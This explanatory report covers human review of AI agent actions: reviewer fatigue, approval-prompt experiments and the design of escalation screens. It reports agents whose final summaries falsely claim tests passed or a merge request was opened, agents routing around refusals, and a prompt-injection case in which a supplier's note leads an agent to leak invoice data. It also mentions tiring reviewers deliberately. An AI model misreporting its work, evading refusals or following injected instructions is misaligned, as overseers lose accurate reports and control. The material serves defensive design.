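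A study in England covered 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. As experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, their rate of finding cancer didn't measurably change, and they made fewer false alarms. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the pattern, so easier cases at the end of a batch can't explain it.

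The finding is strong, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline in detection. The confidence interval is narrow for five extra women, but when scaled to 200 women it includes a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method for deciding which cases software should pass to experts who tire. It relies on a very different curve, based on published data on radiologists reading film mammograms, who found 78% of cancers at first and 66% after 100 continuous readings. A designer could therefore use data on the same kind of work to justify assuming either a steep decline or none. The experts in the English study set their own pace and did skilled work throughout the session. A refund analyst with a steady queue is in a similar position, though with less training. Someone who watches a robotaxi's cameras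 in case something happens is closer to Mackworth's observers, so the half-hour limit is the safer assumption for that person.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of approval prompts for AI agents. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

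The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

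In this test, the testers were a poor backup for the classifier. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in a dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts. Repetition can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

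One likely reason is that the paid testers were working in an environment set up for the study, not in their own code, and may reasonably have assumed that it contained nothing valuable. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably look harder, though nobody has shown how much harder. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's low false-alarm rate on employees' ordinary work comes from a separate test.

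The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, even allowing generously for these limits. If developers working in their own code had four times the testers' catch rate, they would still catch only 54%.

Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A language model graded the sessions, and the figures cover only flagged ones.

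### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, just as a high rate of overridden alerts doesn't establish that prescribers are careless. Users reject 39% of plans, and this difference seems to be stronger evidence, but it could have several explanations besides attention.

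Part of the gap may arise because a plan gives users more steps to object to than a single command does. If each step had the same 3% chance of drawing an objection as a single command, and the objections were independent, users would find something to reject in 39% of 16-step plans, even if they were no more attentive to plans than to commands.

Prompts also differ in how much information they give the reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that plans and file edits get the most detailed displays, while most approval prompts in commercial systems show a raw command on one line. Even a careful reviewer may learn nothing from that line. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your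 Files* (2026). That study collected 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often each problem occurs.

Refusing a command interrupts work already under way, whereas a plan is reviewed before most of the work begins. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It adds that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so a user who refuses one command may soon face another version of it.

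People may approve dangerous commands because they aren't paying attention or because they can't tell what the commands do. Fewer prompts may help with inattention, but they won't help people who don't understand what they are approving. An experiment could separate the two causes by showing some users a plain description of each command's effects while keeping the number of prompts the same.

### A model in which more review makes a system less safe

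Turan models a reviewer who tires. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity (*C*) of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Turan applied this model to his 125 coding actions and varied the threshold of the guard that decides which actions to escalate.

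| Capacity *C* | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is therefore highest when the system escalates only some actions. Each extra escalation gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action, but makes later reviews less reliable until reliability reaches its 20% floor. Beyond a certain point, the harm from less reliable reviews outweighs the benefit of reviewing one more action.

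Turan's result follows from a curve whose slope and floor he chose, and he states that nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. If reliability didn't fall with load, escalating everything would be safest in his model, however poor the reviewer was. The English mammography experts showed no measurable fall in detection. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but they started at 17%, below Turan's floor, and lost about a quarter of a point per prompt, compared with the two points he assumed.

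The model is still useful for checking a proposed trigger. Suppose the shop's reviewer has a capacity of 50 flags a day and follows Turan's curve. With the original trigger, which sends 58.5 flags a day, the reviewer catches 8.9 of the 9 bad refunds flagged. With the stricter trigger, which sends 108.5, the reviewer catches only 6.8 of 9.5, even if every refund stays recallable all day. This drop is a reason to avoid the stricter trigger, separate from the queue. But the formula doesn't include recovery, so it can't show whether a lunch break would restore the reviewer's performance.

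*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval policies under different assumptions about reviewer fatigue, and the ranking of the policies changed with those assumptions. It concludes that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. Someone could also deliberately tire a reviewer with many harmless requests before a harmful one arrives, so a sudden rise in prompts is a reason to slow the agent down.

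### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants set numerical limits on how often an alarm system may interrupt an operator. The main sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their figures from earlier editions:

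| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

Alarm management guidance defines an alarm flood as beginning when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. It also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority and only 5% high priority, so that urgent ones stand out.

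The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the work each alarm requires. The operator has to notice it, investigate, decide, act and then watch whether the plant recovers. According to an article in Chemical Engineering, one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, leaves time for other duties, and about 300 a day is the "maximum manageable". These figures are estimates by experienced engineers. Emerson, which sells control systems, notes that research on operators is still needed to validate the published targets.

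Staff at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. It also lists a shut control valve that the control system showed as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators more time to question the false valve reading, but would not have corrected it.

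Operators can also ignore alarms when the count is low. In 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people and cut the gas supply to Melbourne for two weeks. According to a briefing from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, at or slightly above the "maximum manageable" rate. The plant once produced 8,500 alarms in one shift. Operators used to ignoring a few hundred a day were unlikely to start reading them when thousands arrived.

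The shop's original trigger sends about one flag every ten minutes, which meets the process industry's target. The stricter trigger sends 1.8 every ten minutes, which is close to the limit. But these limits don't suit every kind of review. The mammography experts read about nine women's mammograms in ten minutes without a measurable loss of detection, because reading was their whole task and they finished each case before starting the next. A plant operator has to follow up each alarm while running the plant. A developer who answers prompts while writing a program also has other work, so a limit based on interruptions suits developers better than one based on reading speed.

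### Fewer prompts, breaks, rotation and friction

The obvious first remedy is to cut the number of prompts. The greatest danger of too many is that users turn the gate off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. But how designers cut prompts matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do, while letting an agent run freely in an isolated environment is safe only if the isolation is configured correctly. It found no commercial product that asked only about risky actions, though Claude Code's auto mode now comes close.

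The evidence for breaks is weaker than their popularity suggests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing them, but the mammography study found that experts recalled more women just after a break, with no measured gain in detecting cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the expert chooses. Organizations should probably let reviewers who work through a queue choose when to take breaks. Fixed breaks or changes of watch are the more cautious choice for people who monitor a mostly quiet screen.

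Rotation can mean handing the queue to a fresh reviewer or moving the same reviewer to different work. A fresh reviewer helps against habituation and tiredness, but not if the prompts are uninformative or usually wrong, because the replacement will soon learn to distrust them too. Moving reviewers to other work also helps them keep the skill that review depends on, if they spend the time doing by hand what the agent normally does.

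Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Recording a decision first should reduce over-reliance, because the reviewer has nothing to agree with yet. Reviewers can more easily fall into typing answers by routine, as the hospital prescribers did with their override reasons.

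Friction also takes time, which lengthens the queue. If it adds one minute to the shop's five-minute reviews, the average wait under the original trigger rises from 4.8 minutes to 8.5. Under the stricter trigger, the reviewer would receive 10.85 flags an hour but could finish only 10, so the backlog would keep growing. Designers should therefore add friction only to the few cases with the largest possible losses.

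None of these measures removes the reviewer's reasons to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action not benefit from its approval, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. A shop with a separate refunds desk can do both, but they are much harder to do when the reviewer is a developer who asked an agent for a program and needs it by Friday.

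### Automated first review and the loss of skill

Anthropic's results support a design in which software checks every action and people see only a few. Mitchell and colleagues warn that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that the longer people supervise an automated system, the more they lose the attention and knowledge that supervision needs.

Bainbridge observed that physical skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring a plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who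 must act on an alarm at once doesn't have that time. Bainbridge feared that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The refund desk could lose expertise in the same way. Its first reviewer may have processed thousands of refunds by hand and know how to recognize an unusual one. A successor who has only approved the agent's proposals would have to learn to do so from the agent's cases.

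Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about AI with developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, research on declining critical thinking, and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is indirect, since writing an essay with help is a different task from judging a command. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document to assess, they argue, while an agent's user has to authorise an action within a plan that is still unfolding. That explains why the task is harder but doesn't show that people can't learn it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which may be a sign that they have adapted.

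Mitchell and colleagues accept some automation, which narrows the dispute. They recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement, and limits within which an agent may act without approval. Anthropic goes further by using a classifier to judge whether the user meant to permit an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded deliberately ambiguous instructions. A person who knows what the instructions meant should have an advantage in such cases, but the testers had little chance to show it because they had no project of their own.

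An automated first check doesn't make the person who reviews its blocks more careful. If Anthropic's testers had made the final decision on everything the classifier blocked, and had judged as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands. They would probably do better with fewer prompts and a stated reason for each block, but the experiment didn't test that.

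For a high volume of actions, the evidence favours automated review first, because asking people about everything worked badly even before they could have tired. Relying on automated review may erode people's skills over the long term, but this has not been measured. Bainbridge advised letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. The shop's reviewer could spend some of the time between flags processing ordinary refunds without the agent. A developer who works alone has to choose to write some of the code themselves.

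## What to show the person who decides

Even a rested, attentive reviewer will approve a bad refund if the screen leaves out the fact that makes it bad. A reviewer who sees only a raw command has to look up the context elsewhere or guess.

### What a reviewer needs to know

| Item | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact action | The decision should concern what the software will do, not a summary of it |
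| Its target and destination | The right amount can go to the wrong account |
| What changes if it runs | The name of a command rarely reveals its effect |
| Whether anyone can undo it | A mistake that nobody can reverse deserves more care |
| What the user asked for | An action can be harmless in itself and still go beyond the request |
| Why the system flagged it | The reviewer can start with the suspicious detail and recognise a false alarm sooner |
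| What is uncertain | Otherwise a gap in the records looks like good news |
| The options | Approval and refusal may both be worse than a third choice |
| The time left | The reviewer can decide which case to open first |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the exact action, taken from monitoring software rather than from the agent's paraphrase, and checking it again if any detail changes after the review. Without that second check, a reviewer could approve a $90 refund and the shop could pay $900.

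The effect of an action is harder to display, because it can depend on earlier steps. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable. To recognise the problem, a reviewer must connect the attachment with the earlier copying and the user's original restriction.

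A refund can go wrong in the same way. A customer might change the email address on an account, add a card and then ask for a refund. Each step is ordinary, but a thief who had taken over the account would do the same things.

### Separating records from the agent's own account

Agents write much of the text that people use to check them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and a report listing them all would be too long.

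Claims that match nothing in the log are more serious. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had opened a request to merge its code, but it had only looked at existing records. A person checked both claims by hand. The study's automated method for counting such claims agreed poorly with the hand checks, so its counts are not a reliable measure of how common they are.

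The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from that plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the sequence of steps that a report implied, not whether its conclusions were true, and they don't claim to know the cause. For a reviewer, this means the report is a poorer guide to the agent's steps when the agent has changed course.

People can believe an agent's account of its actions even when it is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web agent. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, accepted the agent's running account that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart in the browser contained two.

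A refund screen should take the amount and the card from the payment request, and the status of the return from the warehouse's records. It should also show the agent's explanation, which may reveal a mistaken assumption, but in a separate, labeled place after the records. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

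*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that outside suppliers write the names and descriptions of their tools, and either may hide what a tool does. The study used a language model to translate these descriptions into plain consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 new tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model matched people's choice of main consequence 90% of the time and their full list of consequences 69% of the time. A plain description is easier to read than a command, but the model makes enough errors that the reviewer also needs a way to open the original request.

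Hossain and colleagues built software that works out the consequences of an agent's actions from records alone. It logs every action. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent read to produce it, so report.csv, for example, remains linked to the raw invoice rows. Before an important action, the software compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

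In a test on 120 violations, the software detected 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 86% with complete records but only 64% when part of the record was missing. A summary built this way can also be wrong, so the screen should show where evidence is missing. If the warehouse system is down, "return status unavailable" is much safer than a blank. When the Citigroup trader's price feed failed, the screen displayed the number the trader expected, which was worse than a blank.

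### Experiments on presentation

Explaining why an agent proposes an action can help reviewers, but it can also lead them to rely on the agent too much. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce this overreliance if they make the advice easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) also reduced overreliance by having people commit to a judgement before they saw the advice.

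Information is more useful to the person deciding when it makes a recommendation easy to check. For example, "The customer qualifies because the camera has been returned" gives a refund reviewer a reason to agree, but a link to the warehouse entry lets them see in a few seconds whether the camera arrived.

These three studies were about advice rather than actions by agents. Hossain and colleagues tested approval prompts directly, with 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

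| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and the log with the relevant entries highlighted. One statement just above the buttons described the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the restriction.

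Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points. With the facts also arranged, harmful approvals fell another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference to approvals. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision. It didn't help with violations that passed through several intermediate files, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the arranged version. A single statement may condense too much in those cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest trying a step-by-step derivation.

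Reviewers also approved harmless requests less often as the prompts became fuller, so part of the gain may come from people refusing more requests of both kinds. The shop's original trigger flags 9 bad refunds and 49.5 harmless ones a day. Moving from the first prompt to the last would stop about 2.8 more bad refunds a day and refuse about 2.9 more honest customers, which is worthwhile if a bad refund harms the shop more than an unfair refusal. But half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, compared with 15.4% of the shop's flags, and reviewers who see fewer bad cases may approve more of both kinds.

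Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a related task: judging whether a web agent's finished answer was correct. Twelve participants tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

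The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the false confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or comfortably people use it.

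The ticks on the checklist may be part of the reason. In the earlier comparison, the researchers ticked a requirement if the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it hadn't. Such a tick looks like the result of a check but only repeats the agent's claim. Hossain and colleagues avoided verdicts, and their volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the arranged prompt than with the log. The tasks differed too much to establish whether the ticks contributed, but a designer can safely reserve ticks for things that a person or an independent record has confirmed.

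The list of assumptions was more clearly useful. In the first study, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. In the later comparison, participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

### How developers and other users read permission requests

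Two studies from the second half of 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey gives a picture of which cues they use:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
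| Checking unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Checking the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focusing on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |

They also considered whether a request fitted the task, and 67.3% were less likely to approve one that didn't. These rules are sensible, but the invoice request would pass them, because sending a report to an auditor is expected and fits the task, and neither the command nor the file name would look suspicious.

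Neither study tested whether developers understood a particular prompt, so the evidence of misreading is anecdotal. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, and the agent did something else. Another asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Both misunderstood how far their permission reached. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

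Previewing a command's effects may help reviewers decide whether to approve it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Most commands have no equivalent of a diff for reviewers to examine, but a preview could provide one by listing, for example, the files that a deletion would remove. However, developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful in general, and Wu and colleagues present the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

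People without a software background may need even more help to see where a task ends. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were outside the scope of the assigned task. One group approved actions one at a time, with a prompt describing each, and allowed about 40% of the out-of-scope actions. Another group first set standing rules for categories such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and about 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, mostly with their approval.

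Users should know when an action they are asked to approve goes beyond their request. They may welcome the extra action, so approving it isn't always a mistake. A line such as "You asked for a refund; this also closes the account" would make the difference clear, and quoting the original request would let users check for themselves.

### Arranging the cases and the buttons

The experiments varied what a prompt contained and how it connected the facts. They didn't test the order of cases or the size of buttons, so advice on those rests mainly on reasoning and incidents.

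A queue should normally put the largest preventable loss first. If it lists cases in order of arrival, a $5 gift code may come before a $900 refund that will soon be irreversible. Each case should also show the most important facts first, so the new card should come before the order number.

Related cases should appear together. If a faulty agent proposes 40 refunds of $400 for the same reason, the reviewer should see one group worth $16,000 rather than 40 small decisions. The danger is that grouping lets people approve in bulk what they haven't read. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of students using AI writing suggestions, observes that most commercial writing tools let users accept suggestions in a batch. A refund screen could let the reviewer hold a whole group with one click but require them to look at the largest and least typical cases before approving it.

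Blocks that nobody at the screen can lift should be separate from warnings that need a decision. The Citigroup trader's window mixed the two in a list of 711 messages. A reviewer doesn't need to act on a blocked order, but each one takes up a line that could have shown a warning. A count of blocked items, with a link to the details, would be enough. The count should stay visible because 65 blocked orders in one basket are a sign that something is wrong with the rest of the basket.

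Approving should take more effort when the stakes are higher. One click is enough for a $50 refund that the shop can recall, but for a very large or irreversible payment the reviewer might have to type the amount. Typing "196 billion" absent-mindedly would have been harder than clicking "OK". *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise proposes stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

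Refusing should take no more effort than approving. A design that asks for a written reason only after a refusal, or hides refusal in a menu, gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve. The screen should also show what a refusal covers. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. The study recommends separate choices for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For the shop, these could be "don't pay this card" and "don't refund this order".

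### A poor escalation and a better one

Suppose the $900 refund is for a camera, and the reviewer receives this:

> **Approval required**
>
> I have reviewed this request carefully. The customer has returned the camera and qualifies for a full refund.
>
> `issue_refund(order=48213, method=pm_2)`
>
> **APPROVE** | More options

A better version, using records the shop already has, would be:

An approval screen for a refund might be headed "Pay $900 to a card added today?" Below the heading, it explains that the shop would be paying for a camera the warehouse has not received, to a card that was not used to buy it. The customer bought the camera (order 48213) with a Mastercard ending 2035, and the refund would go to a Visa ending 4471, added at 09:12 today. The screen quotes the customer's message: "I've posted the camera back. Please refund my new card." It says the refund was held because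 it is over $500 and the card is new, and lists what is not known: whether the parcel is in the post, and whether the old card still works. The agent's explanation, "The customer has returned the camera and qualifies for a full refund," is marked as not checked. The reviewer can pay the new card, pay the old card, wait for the parcel or refuse. If the reviewer approves payment, the shop can recall the money for 30 minutes. Without a decision by 11:40, the refund lapses and the customer receives a message.

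The heading now gives the amount and the destination. The first version omitted the amount and identified the new card only by an internal code, "pm_2".

The sentence below the heading combines the warehouse and payment records, so the reviewer doesn't have to look them up and compare them. It doesn't mention fraud, because an honest customer might have lost the old card and posted the camera yesterday. The reviewer has to weigh that possibility, and the line on what is unknown shows which facts would settle it.

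Quoting the customer shows where the agent's explanation is weak. The customer claimed to have posted the camera, but the agent stated that the customer had returned it. The explanation is now labelled and comes after the records. The sentence about careful review is gone because it gave the reviewer nothing to check.

The reason for the hold points the reviewer to the card. The recall period shows that a mistaken payment can be corrected, but only for a short time. The deadline shows how long the reviewer has to decide and what happens if they don't respond.

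The four buttons are the same size, and refusal is no longer hidden under "More options". In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent stopped for approval, not just accept or reject its suggestion. Here the best choice is probably to wait for the parcel, which the first version didn't offer as an option.

### Completeness and reading time

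The better version has about 140 words and takes a little over half a minute to read. That seems a short time to spend on a $900 decision, but its effect on waiting times depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the arranged prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description. If a fuller prompt adds 17 seconds to each of the shop's reviews, the average wait rises by less than a minute under the original trigger but more than doubles, to 112 minutes, under the stricter one.

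A fuller prompt can also shorten a review. The reviewer may spend much of the five minutes opening the warehouse system, finding the order and comparing card numbers. If the added information saves more time than it takes to read, the queue gets shorter. The designer should therefore time the whole review, including the searches, rather than count the words on the screen.

Developers want more records than they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents asked for lasting records or audit logs, while 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The first screen a shop shows its reviewer can include only what could change the decision, with a link to the complete log. The customer's past addresses could go behind the link unless one of them is the reason for the flag.

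Some reviewers will miss whatever is behind a link. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supported a single point with several screenshots, five of the 12 participants didn't look at them all. The fact that the parcel is missing therefore belongs at the top of the refund screen, even though the warehouse record is only one click away.

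## When nobody answers, and how a stop control must work

The camera refund lapses at 11:40 if nobody has decided by then. The shop could instead have the agent pay at 11:40, pass the case to a manager or leave it waiting. AWS considers approval steps without a time limit a common mistake, because the agent stalls indefinitely if the reviewer is away.

### Four defaults for an unanswered case

| When time runs out | Suits | Main danger |
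|---|---|---|
| The system refuses the action | Payments, deletions and messages that can wait | Refusal can do harm, as with an urgent drug |
| The system goes ahead | Actions where further delay does more harm than the likely errors | The check disappears when reviewers are busiest |
| The case passes to a second person | Large possible losses, with time left for another review | The second person may be unavailable for the same reason |
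| The system moves to a safe state | Vehicles, machines and other processes already under way | A state that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another |

Refusal is the natural default for most gates, since designers add them where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. A customer whose request for a $900 refund expires can ask again.

The designer must also decide what the agent does after a refusal. In Besanson's design, the agent plans something else if a reviewer refuses, but the run ends if nobody answers. Claude Code instead carries on without the blocked action. Carrying on gets more work done, but ending the run is safer if later steps depend on the missing one. For example, an agent that carried on after its refund was blocked might tell the customer that the money was on its way.

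Besanson objects to going ahead by default because doing so disables the escalation rule whenever reviewers are overloaded. The objection is decisive for large payments but weaker where waiting is dangerous. For example, a hospital might allow the first dose of an urgent antibiotic if no pharmacist has answered within 15 minutes, because a missed dose could do more harm than most of the errors a pharmacist would catch.

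Passing the case to a second reviewer only postpones the choice, because that person may not answer either and the case will need another default. Handing over works best when the first reviewer is away from the desk. It failed at Citigroup, where the stand-in desk was busy with the falling market, so the second reviewer should be someone unlikely to be busy with the same emergency. The handover should also make clear who now owns the case, or each person may assume that the other is dealing with it.

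### Why a stopped system isn't always safe

Refusing an action that hasn't begun leaves things as they were, but a process already under way may have no neutral option, as when Waymo's cars sat stationary during the San Francisco blackout. A taxi halfway across a junction may be safest if it finishes crossing and then pulls over.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, excludes machines whose risks an emergency stop would not reduce. On the machines it covers, some equipment may have to keep running after an emergency stop. One of the standard's examples is the magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal while a tool cuts it. If the stop also cut power to the magnet, the metal could fly loose.

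Software has similar dependencies. If the shop shuts down its whole refund system to stop a faulty agent, it may also shut down the program that recalls mistaken payments. The designer should list what must keep working during a stop and ask what happens if many systems enter their safe state at once.

### Setting the timer

The timer must run out while the default can still do some good. With an alert, it must leave enough time to undo the action before the reversal window closes. With a gate, there is nothing to reverse yet, so the timer must run out before waiting starts to do real harm. Besanson blurs this difference by giving held purchase orders a ten-minute "reversibility window". The timer for a held order should depend on how long the business can wait for the goods.

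The timer must also give reviewers long enough to answer. Suppose that cases leave the queue when their time runs out, and that arrivals and review times follow the same assumptions as before. With a timer of *T* hours, the share of cases that run out of time is

(*μ* − *λ*)*z* / (*μ* − *λz*), where *z* = e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*T*)

For the shop's single reviewer, who can finish 12 cases an hour, this gives:

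| Timer | Run out under the original trigger | Run out under the stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 22% (13 a day) | 31% (34 a day) |
| 30 minutes | 2.4% (1.4 a day) | 11% (12 a day) |
| 60 minutes | 0.1% (one every 16 days) | 4.3% (4.6 a day) |

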